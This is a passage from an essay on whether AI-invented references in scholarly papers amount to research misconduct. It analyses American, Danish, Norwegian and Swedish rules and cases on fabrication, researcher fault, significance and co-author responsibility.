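Suppose the researcher in the laboratory paper also compares the damage in her dish with the 12 per cent in the invented trial, and concludes that her test predicts harm in patients. That conclusion can't be validated without the trial, so on Resnik and Hosseini's reading the reference counts as data, even though the paper is neither a review nor a bibliometric study. Nielsen's opinion could support either answer. The trial is still not the object of her research, but he also relies on the professor's references having had no bearing on the findings, whereas this reference affects hers. I think a test based on what the findings depend on handles this case better than one based on what the researcher set out to study.

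The object of research also varies by discipline. A gymnastics manual from the 1930s may be the main evidence for a historian of sport but is at most background for a physiologist. If a chatbot invents such a manual, Nielsen would presumably call it fabricated data in the historian's article but not in the physiologist's. The distinction can be difficult to apply when a historical article uses the same book as both source and background.

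An invented reference might also count as fabrication under the American definition for a reason that Resnik and Hosseini do not explore. The definition covers making up "data or results", and the sentence "12 of 100 patients developed liver injury" reports a result that nobody obtained. On this view, the laboratory researcher has reported a made-up result in her introduction, whether or not the reference itself is data. The same reasoning would not apply to an invented reference attached to a general remark, such as that liver injury is a serious problem. An obvious objection is that "results" means the results of the research that the paper reports, and Resnik and Hosseini's focus on findings supports that reading. But the definition doesn't say so, and by Ankura's account ORI refers to references that are not "data or results", which leaves the question open.

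The readings also differ on grant applications. The American regulation covers proposing research as well as reporting it, but an application usually has few findings to validate, so its references would rarely be data in Resnik and Hosseini's sense. The Danish Board, however, held in its grant application case that the undisclosed creation and use of fictitious references in planning research is fabrication.

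### Real papers with false descriptions

Resnik and Hosseini call two other kinds of bad citation poor scholarship and irresponsible, but not misconduct. They illustrate both with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In one, an author correctly reports Kuhn's view of scientific revolutions but spells his name "Tomas" and dates *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to 1963 instead of 1962. In the other, the author cites the real book for a claim about ethical standards that it doesn't contain. An invented reference would cite a 1998 book on the ethics of science and technology that Kuhn never wrote.

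AI errors don't fit neatly into these categories. In the test of GPT-4o on mental health topics that Resnik and Hosseini cite, 56 per cent of 176 references contained errors and one in five were invented, so wrong details were more common than invention. A partly real reference counts as badly copied, rather than invented, if a reader could still tell which article the author meant. A reader could easily do so with "Tomas Kuhn, 1963". If the title, year and co-authors are all wrong, it is hard to identify any real work behind the reference.

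Misdescribing a real paper poses a harder problem. It can mislead more than an invented reference does, because a reader or journal that checks only whether the paper exists will find it and be reassured. It is also common. Resnik and Hosseini cite a recent meta-analysis in which almost 17 per cent of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. Roughly half of those, or about one quotation in twelve, contained a major error, such as citing a source that did not support the claim at all. If inventing a source for a false claim can be misconduct, it is hard to see why attaching the same claim to a real source never could be.

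In a review article, I don't think the exclusion holds, even on Resnik and Hosseini's own reasoning. Suppose that the fifth trial in the systematic review is real and found liver injury in 2 of 100 patients, but the chatbot's summary gives 12. The reviewer copies the number, and the rate in her review is again 4 per cent instead of 2. The American definition of falsification includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the record misrepresents the research. The Act that Folketinget passed in 2017 also covers changing or omitting them. If the trials are the review's data, the reviewer has reported changed data, and the only questions left are about fault and seriousness. Resnik and Hosseini rule out falsification for invented references because nothing existing was changed, but in this case the chatbot changed a real trial's result.

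The objection is stronger for the introduction of the laboratory paper. Suppose the researcher cites a real trial that found no liver injury and says that it did. Resnik and Hosseini would not call that fabrication, and presumably neither would Nielsen. They would not call the invented reference in the same sentence fabrication either, so their readings are at least consistent, though they cover neither error. Riis's reading covers the invented reference but may or may not cover the misdescribed trial. If a false finding attributed to a real paper is also an "undisclosed construction", a large share of ordinary bad citation becomes fabrication, and the Board has to rely on fault and significance to exclude nearly all of it. If it is not, Danish law is harsher on an invention that anyone can detect with a search than on one that takes a careful reading to find.

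There is still a case for treating an invented reference differently from a false description of a real paper. Scholars disagree about what a paper shows, and the American definition of misconduct expressly excludes differences of opinion. An author who misreads Kuhn may have read him in good faith, but nobody can have read a book that does not exist. An invented reference is therefore easier to prove and harder to excuse. This argument is weaker when an AI tool wrote the description, because the researcher may not have opened the real paper either. The researcher's conduct is then the same in both cases, and whether it counts as fabrication can depend on whether the chatbot happened to attach its claim to a real paper.

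## Whether failing to check AI output is recklessness or honest error

When an invented reference counts as fabrication, investigators still have to judge how far the researcher was at fault. In most such cases, the researcher seems not to have intended the fabrication, but used a chatbot's output without checking it. Resnik and Hosseini argue that under American rules this failure to check can be reckless, and therefore misconduct. Researchers who have made this error usually call it a mistake.

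### The argument for recklessness

Resnik and Hosseini argue that because generative AI tools are known to invent facts and references, responsible use requires people, at the bare minimum, to check the output for "veracity, accuracy, and validity". Researchers who skip this check show indifference to the risk of fabrication, and HHS defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk. Resnik and Hosseini compare such researchers to reckless drivers, who do not care about the dangers they pose to others.

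The argument also assumes that checking is easy, which Resnik and Hosseini mostly leave unstated. A skipped check does not prove indifference, since a researcher might reluctantly skip a precaution that took a month. But searching for a title takes perhaps two minutes, so checking a paper with 40 references takes about 80 minutes. When people can remove a risk that easily and don't, they quite likely don't care about it.

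A researcher may also fail to check AI output without being indifferent to its accuracy. They may have meant to check and forgotten, thought a co-author had done it, or believed that chatbots copy references from a database. These mistakes are careless, but they resemble those of a driver who misses a red light, who may only be inattentive, more than those of a reckless driver who sees the light and speeds up.

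A researcher can quickly check whether a cited work exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. At half an hour each, 40 papers take 20 hours. Skipping the check is therefore much weaker evidence of indifference when a chatbot has misdescribed a real paper than when it has invented one.

Investigators have little precedent to go on. Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that only a few misconduct findings have been based on recklessness alone, without knowledge or intent.

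### Whether the researcher must have known

Resnik and Hosseini mostly rely on what the research community knows when they call the tendency of AI tools to invent references well known. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), which appeared two months after their article, a university needs evidence that the researcher personally knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and acted with indifference to it. It isn't enough that the researcher should have taken more care, unless they knew there was a risk "under the particular circumstances". A departure from accepted practice isn't enough by itself either. The guidance is not binding, but ORI reviews universities' cases, so committees have good reason to follow it.

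In the United States, Resnik and Hosseini's argument therefore needs evidence of what the particular researcher knew, beyond what people generally know. Publicity about invented references can provide some of that evidence. Judges have fined lawyers for submitting invented citations, and NIH has warned its applicants that AI tools may produce references that do not exist. At Aarhus University in Denmark, Omnibus' *AU professor warns* reported that an anthropologist had caught ChatGPT making up articles, and that students had asked the library for works that did not exist. A committee could reasonably infer that a biomedical researcher who uses chatbots every week in 2026 has heard of the problem. The inference is weaker for a beginner, as the Copenhagen professor said he was.

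In Denmark the Board can skip this step, because it treats the problem as generally known.

The American rule is awkward because a researcher who never reads the warnings about AI is safer from a finding of misconduct than a colleague who does. Its defenders can answer that such a finding may end a career, and that the law should reserve it for people who chose to run a risk. Recklessness could also become too easy to prove. If reading a newspaper counts as knowing the risk, and an unchecked list counts as indifference, then almost any careless use of a chatbot is reckless, and the American rules exclude negligence in name only, at least where AI is involved. ORI's phrase about particular circumstances guards against this by directing a committee to consider the tool and the task.

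### Tools trusted only to polish

Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing who leads a team developing AI for health care, did not notice that an AI tool had inserted an invented source into his manuscript. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that he had routinely used AI tools to polish his papers for grammar, formatting and other details. A few weeks after he submitted the manuscript, the journal asked him about the reference. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove. He then led an audit of invented references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers.

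The account is Topaz's own, and Bove does not name the tool or report whether Topaz compared the manuscript before and after polishing. But the story embarrasses Topaz, which makes it more believable, and it fits how language models work, since a model asked to polish a passage writes it out again. Alterations may be harder to notice than additions. Fortune (2026) reported that in papers from the AI conference NeurIPS, models had started from real references and expanded an author's initials into a guessed first name, added or dropped co-authors, or reworded the title.

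Resnik and Hosseini's argument, taken literally, implies that Topaz would have been reckless if the reference had served as data, because he missed an invented reference despite knowing that AI tools produce them. That seems too harsh. He knew that chatbots invent sources when people ask for them, but he may not have known that a tool could add one to a finished text. He also had little reason to recheck a list he believed was unchanged. Under ORI's guidance, he could say that he did not know of the risk in those circumstances.

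NIH gives some support to a researcher who used AI to polish a manuscript, because it lists editing and polishing text among the things researchers can do with AI, if their institution, journal and funder allow it. In the same list, NIH tells them to review their work carefully and confirm that the information is accurate. Thomas Riis, a Copenhagen law professor, takes much the same view in University Post, where he says that proofreading with AI is fine but the researcher has to check the output.

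Checking a polished text takes even less effort than checking a new one, because software can compare the reference lists from before and after in seconds. But only someone who suspects the tool would think to do this, so skipping the check is evidence of indifference only if the researcher already knew that polishing can change references. Topaz could not say he didn't know this a second time, and the excuse will become less convincing from others as stories like his spread.

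Danish law is less forgiving, though here too a researcher who used AI to polish their writing has a better case than one who asked it for sources. The Board has remarked generally that AI tools can generate false answers, which applies less clearly to a researcher who wanted better grammar and had not asked a question. Still, an author is supposed to know the works on their own reference list. Failing to notice one unfamiliar title among 50 looks like ordinary negligence, but failing to notice ten, or one attributed to "John Doe", would be much harder to excuse.

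### How often the tools invent references

How far a researcher can reasonably trust a tool depends partly on how often it is wrong. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) tested six tools in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*. Thirteen health sciences librarians from ten institutions in Massachusetts asked each tool for peer-reviewed articles on "teach-back", in which patients repeat instructions in their own words before they leave hospital, and on whether low-bacteria diets affect sepsis or length of stay. After each answer, they asked for more articles, up to three times.

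The librarians searched for every reference in PubMed (the main free database of medical literature), in the named journal and on the web. They counted a reference as invented if they found no matching source. A reference with the wrong year or volume counted as real, so the figures leave out many smaller errors.

| Tool | Different references returned | Invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
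| ChatGPT | 154 | 125 | 81% |
| Copilot | 99 | 72 | 73% |
| Gemini | 88 | 63 | 72% |
| Claude | 78 | 31 | 40% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 3 | 6.5% |

OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, invented no references. The references invented by other tools all had titles that seemed relevant, so a reader could not have identified them by subject.

Asking a chatbot for real references was not a reliable precaution. The librarians included the word "real" in their request about diets but not in the one about teach-back. With repeated references counted, 81 per cent of ChatGPT's references were invented for teach-back and 57 per cent for diets, but Gemini's share was higher for diets, at 82 per cent compared with 55 per cent for teach-back. The topics also differed, so the word may have made no difference.

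The article appeared in October 2026, but the librarians ran their tests in August and September 2024, using versions the companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5. The figures therefore can't show how often current tools invent references. They are more useful for judging older manuscripts, because investigators have to consider what a researcher could have known at the time of writing. The Copenhagen professor's manuscript dates from June 2024 at the latest. Anyone who asked ChatGPT for medical sources that summer and looked up the first five would very probably have found an invented one.

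Newer tools should be better, but a low rate for each reference can still leave a substantial risk for a whole paper. If a tool invents a share p of its references, and the errors are independent, the chance that a list of n references contains at least one invention is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI tool invents 3 per cent of the references it gives, a list of 40 has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one invented reference. The chance is 33 per cent if the tool invents one reference in 100, and 4 per cent if it invents one in 1,000. So a researcher can be right to trust each reference but wrong to assume that the whole list is free of invented ones.

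At an error rate of one in 1,000, relying on the tool begins to resemble relying on a library catalogue, which also contains occasional faulty records. That would matter in Denmark, where reasonable trust directly rebuts a charge of gross negligence. The outcome is less certain in the United States. The HHS definition of recklessness requires a known risk but sets no minimum size, so a researcher who knows of a tiny risk seems to meet that part of it. However, the Online Ethics Center describes recklessness as involving a large and unjustifiable risk, and it is difficult to call researchers indifferent for accepting odds that careful people accept elsewhere.

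But researchers rarely know the rate for the tool they use. The librarians' results took two years to appear in print, and by then the versions they described were old. Someone who says "the new ones are much better" may be right, but is usually going by impression. Morten Rosenmeier, another of the Copenhagen law professors, points out in University Post that AI expresses itself so confidently that users may come to see it as a credible source.

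Invented references have become more common in print even as AI tools have improved. Bove reports that Topaz's audit found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and in one of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The most likely reason is wider use of these tools.

### One review article and four researchers

Suppose a researcher uses a chatbot to help write a review of a drug's side effects. The chatbot supplies 60 references, three of them invented, and the invented studies change the review's findings. The references are then clearly data and clearly matter, so the only remaining question is the researcher's fault. The likely outcomes below are inferences from the rules and rulings, since no published case exactly matches any of the scenarios.

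| What the researcher knew and did | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Had never heard that chatbots invent references, and checked nothing | Not reckless | Probably grossly negligent |
| Had read a university policy that warned of it, and checked nothing | Probably reckless | Grossly negligent |
| Knew of the risk, looked up ten references and found all ten real | Probably not reckless | Uncertain |
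| Heard from a colleague that one study could not be found, and submitted the review unchanged | Reckless or knowing | Grossly negligent or intentional |

**Unaware of the risk.** This researcher has plainly departed from accepted practice, because she reviewed studies she never opened. ORI's guidance does not treat that alone as recklessness. A committee might reply that she knew she could get papers wrong if she had not read them. But the known risk has to be one of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the risk of misdescribing the literature is not quite the same. Her defence depends on the committee believing she was unaware, which will get harder each year. In Denmark it would probably fail anyway, since reading the studies is most of a reviewer's job and inexperience with AI did not excuse the Copenhagen professor.

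In the United States, the key question about an AI policy is whether the researcher knew of its warning. An unread email with the policy attached shows only that she should have known. A signed training form, or a message in which she discusses the policy, is much better evidence that she did. A policy that says "AI can make mistakes" is also weaker proof than one that says chatbots invent references and tells researchers to look up each one.

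Following a policy can also protect a researcher, as it helped the Danish grant applicants whom the Board cleared. Denmark's national code of conduct has covered AI since January 2026, but the passage that University Post quotes is about disclosing AI use in articles, not checking AI output. Because the passage also isn't legally binding, following it alone would be a poor defence.

If three of 60 references are invented, a random sample of ten will miss all three 57 per cent of the time, and a sample of 30 will miss them 12 per cent of the time. A researcher who checked ten and stopped was therefore more likely than not to be falsely reassured. But she did check, so it is hard to call her indifferent. Her mistake was using a poor method, which in the United States is at most negligence.

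That conclusion depends on how she chose the ten. If she picked works she already knew, she tested nothing. Checking only a chatbot's first answer can be just as misleading. When Ettien and colleagues asked Copilot about teach-back, all 30 references in its first answers were real, but 18 of the 35 in the next round were invented.

The Danish Board might be stricter with a reviewer who opened only ten of 60 studies, because that reviewer has described 50 without seeing them. Opening only ten of 60 studies cited in the introduction to a laboratory paper would look more like an ordinary lapse.

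After the colleague's message, she certainly knew of a risk in this particular case, yet she left the study in. If she had searched for it and found nothing, she acted knowingly; if she never searched, she was reckless. An American committee has to choose between these findings, because under the Office of Research Integrity's guidance conduct can be both intentional and knowing, but a finding of recklessness excludes the other two. The Danish Board can avoid the choice by finding "at least" gross negligence.

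The message also matters for the two invented entries that her colleague did not notice, because one false entry is good reason to doubt the rest of a list from the same source. Deleting the reported study and leaving the others unchecked would be little better, as would asking the chatbot for a replacement and pasting that in. Topaz's case is different because the journal's query came after he had submitted, and nobody had warned him before.

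### Proving what the researcher knew

Investigators start with a reference that they cannot trace to any publication. It may have come from a chatbot, a tool for polishing text or another author's published reference list, or the researcher may have made it up.

Researchers often do not disclose that they used AI. Glynn (2024) analysed 768 examples of undeclared AI use in academic literature, and thinks they are probably a small fraction of the total, much of which may be undetectable. Bove describes a study in which an American medical journal found some AI-generated text in 36 per cent of its papers, while only 9 per cent of researchers disclosed AI use when asked before submission. If those figures are roughly right, most of the journal's AI users did not disclose it even when they only had to answer a question on a form, and researchers facing an accusation have more reason to conceal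 it.

Denying the use of AI weakens the argument for recklessness, which rests on the known tendency of AI tools to fabricate. If a committee can't show that the researcher used one, it can't say that they ignored the risk of using it. But if a dozen cited works do not exist and no software produced them, the committee may wonder whether the researcher made them up on purpose. Someone who admits using a chatbot at least has an innocent explanation for the references.

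The Office of Research Integrity lists the evidence that may reveal a researcher's state of mind: emails from the time, hard drives and metadata, successive versions of a manuscript, interviews, and the researcher's written replies. In AI cases, the manuscript versions may be the most useful. If 14 references appear in a draft at once, together with the paragraphs that cite them, they probably came from a single paste. If the references were correct in one draft and wrong in the next, after language editing, it becomes believable that an AI tool changed them while polishing the text. A saved chat would be even more useful, because it would show whether the researcher asked the tool for sources, for better grammar, or to make something up.

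ORI also lists signs that someone acted intentionally and knowingly, and several of these are less reliable when an AI tool invented the material. One is that the falsifications all support the researcher's hypothesis. That pattern would suggest a purpose if a person had invented the references, but a chatbot asked for sources that support a claim will supply ones that seem to, real or invented, so the pattern appears even if the researcher believed every one. Another sign is motive, such as a wish to satisfy a referee, but a referee's request for more literature might as easily lead an honest author to use a chatbot as lead a dishonest one to invent references. The number of false references also proves less, because a tool can produce 20 in the time a person needs to think of one.

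Under the American regulation, destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct only if the institution proves that the researcher did so intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation. Failing to hand over records counts if the researcher claims to have them and refuses to provide them. A missing chat history is therefore not evidence of misconduct under these rules if the researcher cleared it months before learning of the allegation or never kept one.

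### Two denials in Sweden

Swedish investigators reached different results in the cases of two researchers who denied that AI invented their references. According to ENRIO's *Country Report Sweden*, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof) investigates and assesses misconduct under a 2019 Act. The Act defines misconduct as a serious deviation from good research practice through fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed intentionally or through gross negligence.

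One case concerned a doctoral thesis at Lund University with 14 invented references. According to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*, the researcher denied using AI tools and blamed stress and the reference tools that had compiled the bibliography. The false entries were only in the reference list, and the citations in the text were correct, so the researcher argued that there was no forgery or plagiarism and supplied a corrected list. The board still found misconduct.

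That is a severe result if the explanation was true. Correct citations in the text suggest that the author was citing real works and that something went wrong when the list was compiled, which is close to what Topaz describes. But 14 wrong entries are a lot to miss in a finished thesis, and failing to read a reference list can be grossly negligent whatever caused the errors. A board that applies a gross negligence standard can judge the care someone took with the final text without establishing which software they used. An American committee would find that harder, because it must prove that the researcher knew of a risk, and few people think a reference manager might introduce fabrications.

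The other case concerned Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Critics alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained invented references and other signs of AI use. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reported in September that the board had dismissed the case. Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes".

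Editing can produce a reference that matches nothing, as when an author merges two entries or replaces a title and leaves the old names beside it. If that happened here, there were real works behind the references, and the errors were at most careless. The dismissal means there is no finding against her, but it does not by itself confirm her account of the errors, because a case under the Act fails if any one of fabrication, seriousness or gross negligence is missing.

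## How much an invention has to matter

Danish law excuses fabrication that had "little significance" in planning, performing or reporting the research, even when the researcher was grossly negligent. Norway's requirement that a breach be serious has much the same effect. Boards in both countries therefore have to decide how much an invented reference mattered.

### Why the law excuses minor fabrication

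The Danish exception predates the Act, since the Board's predecessor could already drop a case if the misconduct had little significance for the scientific message. In the notes to the bill, the ministry said it was keeping this threshold, under which only serious breaches of good scientific practice count as misconduct. The Board reprints the passage in a ruling on plagiarism, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Afgørelse* (2025). Norway's ministry likewise wanted to reserve the term "misconduct" for the most serious breaches.

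The main argument for a threshold is that findings should be proportionate to the fabrication. Without one, a researcher who invents a source for a passing remark would receive the same finding as one who fakes a clinical trial, and that finding can end a career. A threshold lets the Board acknowledge the fabrication and still leave the case to the university as possible questionable research practice.

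One objection to the Danish exception is that it does not mention fault. As worded, it covers a researcher who deliberately invents one trivial reference as well as one who fails to notice an invented one. Yet a researcher who invents small things on purpose may endanger research more than one who carelessly lets a larger error through.

### How the Danish Board measures significance

The Act does not define little significance, but the ministry gave two examples in the notes, which are plagiarism of unimportant passages in methods sections and similar places, and "entirely peripheral" fabrication or falsification of minor extent that does not affect the research. The Board looks at how many instances there are, where they appear and what they contribute to the scientific message. Thomas Riis told University Post that no particular number of copied words automatically leads to a finding,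 and that decisions gradually show where the boundary lies.

So far, the Board's plagiarism rulings best show how much an invention has to matter. Case 2025-06 concerned the PhD thesis with 38 plagiarised passages that the Copenhagen professor's lawyer has used against the Board. The candidate said that only 816 words, or 0.72 per cent of the thesis, were open to question, and that they gave background on legal history. The candidate also said they had written the sections early, returned to them three years later and mistaken the wording for their own. The main supervisor supported this account.

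The Board called the extent of the plagiarism not insignificant. It noted that text-matching software had found a 12 per cent overlap with other texts, much higher than the candidate's figure, though such software can also count correctly quoted text. It still excused the candidate because none of the copied passages were in the candidate's own analysis.

Five months later the Board reached the opposite result in a similar case (no. 2025-08). The candidate's lawyer put the overlap at less than 1 per cent of the thesis, mostly in sections that reported other people's work (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, *Afgørelse*, 2026). The Board found 39 plagiarised passages, many of them in the analysis and some in the results and the conclusion. The source of most of them was missing from the reference list, and the Board thought that some of the copied text could raise doubts about the data behind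 the thesis. It found misconduct, as it had in another thesis with only nine copied passages, some of them in the analysis.

In plagiarism cases, the Board gives more weight to where passages appear than to how many there are, so nine passages can be misconduct in one case while 38 are not in another. The number still counts towards fault, and in case 2025-06 the Board relied on it to find gross negligence.

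### Six invented references in Norway

On 13 February 2025 the library of a Norwegian faculty received a message from another college about an article in health and social care. One work in the reference list could not be found, and spot checks had turned up two more. The sender suggested that AI might have generated them. The institution's staff found another two, and a sixth in a second article by the same first author, a PhD candidate. They also found faulty links to works that did exist.

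The candidate and the supervisor, a professor who co-authored both articles, said they did not understand what had happened and blamed revision and editing. Fifteen days after the first message, the supervisor sent the institution an account of the references and the works the authors had meant to cite.

| Invented references | What was wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two in the first article | Author and year correct in the text, but the entry in the list matched no work | Replaced |
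| One in the first article | Author correct, year wrong | Replaced |
| One in the first article | Year wrong, and apparently the author too | Replaced |
| One in the first article | Author and year matched no work; the authors suspected a mix-up | Deleted |
| One in the second article | No such work | Deleted |

Both deleted references had stood beside others that supported the same claim.

In its report of 27 March 2025, the faculty held that the authors had cited fictitious sources. It placed the breach in the grey zone between serious and less serious, but classed it as less serious and asked for corrections.

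On 9 April the institution's integrity committee found misconduct by both authors and recommended retracting the first article. National guidelines for the social sciences and humanities mention "false sources" under fabrication, and the committee had no doubt that the breach was serious. It argued that nonexistent sources clearly matter for the research result and undermine trust in the rest of the work. The references also named real researchers, which the committee considered aggravating because it linked innocent people to misconduct.

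The committee did not believe the authors' explanations and thought AI was the likely cause. It added that it did not need to establish whether AI had been used, because errors on this scale went beyond carelessness.

The candidate appealed, denied using AI and blamed mess, carelessness and a failing memory. Several references listed real researchers in the field as first authors, so the candidate could have quickly looked up the correct works. The candidate's lawyer argued that this showed the candidate had believed the references were right. The lawyer also pointed out that most of the errors were on one page of an introduction and that none of the article's main findings depended on them.

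### The commission's reasoning

The national commission, Granskingsutvalget, reversed the finding on 20 March 2026. It began with its distinction between the core of fabrication, which is constructing data or information, and the edge, which includes false information that matters less to the knowledge a work is meant to provide.

The commission held that an introduction's account of existing knowledge is not research data as such, but considered it essential to the article because readers use it to judge what the article adds. It concluded that invented references in an introduction are normally at the outer edge of fabrication, and that whether they are misconduct depends on how much they matter to the presentation or the analysis.

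The commission also said that invented references would clearly be fabrication if the claims in the text had no basis in real literature or gave a distorted picture of what is known. In its view, neither applied here. The authors had proposed real works for all but two of the references, and only one word of the text had to change. The commission inferred that the invented references had very little effect on the account of earlier research or the interpretation of the data, and judged them closer to carelessness than to making up information.

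The commission next considered whether the references were another kind of serious breach. They clearly broke the norms of good citation practice, because readers could not trace the claims, and the familiar names could suggest wider support than the claims had. Several minor breaches can also add up to a serious one. But the commission again held that the references had not affected the articles, so it found that the breach was not serious.

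This settled the case, so the commission did not have to rule on gross negligence. It still commented on the candidate's negligence, giving no weight to the part-time job or inexperience because universities teach citation from the bachelor's level. It treated the references' plausible look as somewhat mitigating because it made them harder to spot. The integrity committee had counted the references' use of real researchers' names against the authors.

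The commission thought nobody had shown how the errors arose, yet it concluded that they were closer to carelessness than to construction. These two views are hard to reconcile, because both terms partly describe how an error comes about. The Norwegian standard of proof may justify the conclusion, since doubt about the facts has to favour the researcher. But in that case the commission had only failed to find construction, and had not found that the errors were careless.

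### Facts or legal tests

| | Norwegian case 2026/7 | Danish case 2024-07 | Danish case 2025-06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Six invented references in two published articles | Ten invented passages with references in an unpublished manuscript | 38 plagiarised passages in a PhD thesis |
| Place | Mostly introductions | Introduction | Mainly a background chapter |
| Cause | Never established; the author denied using AI | AI | Copying, which the candidate called unintentional |
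| Fault | Negligence, in a remark that did not decide the case | At least gross negligence | At least gross negligence |
| Significance | Very limited, because the text could stand almost unchanged | More than "entirely peripheral" | Little, because the analysis was unaffected |
| Result | Breach, but not misconduct | Misconduct | Not misconduct; referred to the university |

The two cases about invented references had different outcomes mostly because their facts differed. The Copenhagen professor's manuscript also contained invented passages, which he himself calls absurd. He could hardly have kept those passages and replaced the invented references with real ones. Under the Norwegian commission's test, an introduction whose claims have no basis in real literature is clearly fabrication, so he might well have lost in Norway too.

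The Norwegian candidate, on the other hand, might have avoided a finding in Denmark, because the Board also requires gross negligence. It is less certain whether the fabrication would have been found significant. Six references spread over two articles might count as peripheral and minor, but in the professor's case the Board relied on the fact that an introduction influences the research design, according to Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed. That is true of almost any introduction. If it were enough by itself, the exception would hardly ever cover an invented reference in an introduction, although the ministry plainly expected some fabrication to be excused.

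The legal tests have more effect on the order in which questions are decided. The Norwegian commission considers how much the invention mattered when it decides whether the breach is serious, and if the breach is not serious, the case ends. The Danish Board usually decides on the prohibited act and on fault before it considers significance. As a result, the Danish candidate in case 2025-06 avoided a finding of misconduct but received a ruling that describes grossly negligent plagiarism, while the Norwegian candidate received only a remark about negligence.

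Neither explanation accounts for the two Danish results, because the same Board applied the same exception to material that was mainly background in both cases. University Post reported that the legal opinion for the professor calls the results inconsistent. The December 2025 ruling helps this argument, because the Board held that the plagiarism had little significance for performing and reporting the research but did not mention planning, which the Act also covers. The candidate had written the plagiarized sections early in the project, when they were most likely to affect its plan. In the professor's case, the Board treated influence on the research design as a reason to find misconduct, even though the professor was adapting a finished article.

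The Board's best defence is that the second of the ministry's two examples is stricter than the first. In the first, the plagiarised passages only have to be unimportant. In the second, the fabrication is entirely peripheral, minor in extent and without effect on the research. This suggests that the ministry expected less tolerance for fabrication than for plagiarism, and ten invented passages in one introduction are not obviously minor in extent. The professor's lawyer can reply that the ministry offered these only as examples. The Board quoted them in December but did not use the difference between them to explain why the two cases came out differently.

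### Finding the support afterwards

Suppose an author asks a chatbot to write an introduction and publishes it with six invented references. When a reader complains, the author finds six real articles that support the same sentences and sends them to the journal. The text does not need to change. Read literally, the Norwegian commission's criterion excuses this author, because the claims turn out to be supported by real literature and do not give a distorted picture.

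That result has some merit. Significance concerns the effect on the research, and a reader who relied on those sentences was not misled about the subject. The law assesses the author's carelessness separately, as a question of fault, but a Norwegian case ends before anyone assesses fault if the breach is not serious. The commission applied the same reasoning to the category of other serious breaches, so a case brought on that ground would fail as well. Even an author who had invented the references on purpose might avoid a misconduct finding if real support for the claims existed.

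Such support will often exist. A chatbot writes sentences that resemble what others have written, so its general claims about a well-studied subject are often true, and someone has probably published evidence for them. An author in a small field, or one making an unusual claim, would have more trouble finding a replacement source. The criterion can therefore favour one of two authors who behaved the same way, depending on how much others have published.

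The amount of text that has to change is also an unreliable measure. Take two ways of citing one real study and two invented ones:

- "Several studies have found that home visits reduce loneliness."
- "Home visits reduce loneliness."

If the author deletes the invented references, the first sentence has to change because "several" is now false, but the second can stay. In both cases, a reader who saw three references would have believed that the evidence was three times as broad as it was. The commission recognised this kind of harm when it discussed citation practice, but its criterion doesn't cover it. An author could place an invented reference beside every real one in an introduction and later delete all the invented ones without having to change the wording.

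The one word changed in the Norwegian articles may not have been trivial either. In a separate appeal to Granskingsutvalget, the supervisor identified it as *kunnskapsoppsummering*, a summary of existing knowledge. If the sentence credited its claim to such a summary and the real source was a single study, the original overstated the evidence. The commission did not quote the sentence in its ruling on the candidate, so the ruling does not show whether this happened. The commission also did not describe checking for itself that the replacement works supported the claims. It said only that nothing suggested errors in the articles once the authors had corrected them.

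The candidate had a stronger case than the author who finds support afterwards, because some of the invented references resembled the works that replaced them. Three had the right author, and two of those also had the right year, as a garbled reference to a real work might. The resemblance isn't conclusive, because language models also attach made-up titles to real authors and years, which the integrity committee suspected had happened here.

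Evidence from before the complaint would better distinguish the two authors. A downloaded copy of the cited article, an entry in a reference manager or an early draft with the correct title would show that the candidate had relied on a real work and that the later correction only repaired the reference. Without such evidence, a successful replacement shows that the claim was defensible, but not that the author had any source for it at publication. The commission could still give weight to the limited harm, but it would have less reason to treat the replacement as a sign of mere carelessness.

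## Who answers when a paper has several authors

In the Norwegian case, the doctoral candidate's supervisor, a professor, was second author of both articles with invented references, and a professor at a foreign university was third author of one. The supervisor appealed separately. On 20 March 2026, the day it cleared the candidate, the national commission also ruled on how much responsibility a co-author who had not written the passages in question bore for the failure (case 2026/6).

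### What an author agrees to

The commission judged the supervisor by the four authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which Norwegian researchers know as the Vancouver recommendations. A person has to meet all four to count as an author.

| ICMJE criterion | Could an AI tool meet it? |
|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data | Arguably |
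| Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content | It can draft |
| Final approval of the published version | No |
| Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work | No |

The first two criteria describe work, much of which a chatbot can do, but the other two are commitments. Someone who approves a final version could have refused to, and someone who accepts accountability has to reply when an editor writes years later about a reference that nobody can find. A chatbot can generate a reply, but it has no reputation or job at stake, and no committee can hold it to its answer. An AI tool therefore can't be an author, even of a text it drafted entirely, and the people who put their names on the paper are responsible for the tool's errors.

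The fourth criterion is less clear about how those people share responsibility for errors. Authors agree to make sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are investigated and resolved. On a narrow reading, this duty starts when somebody raises a question, and an author meets it by helping to answer. On a broad reading, every author answers for the accuracy of every part from the day of publication. ICMJE's accompanying text partly supports both readings. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, which implies that they divide the work. It also expects them to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. Authors might base that confidence on long acquaintance or on a check, but only a check will find an invented reference.

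### Correcting a paper and answering for misconduct

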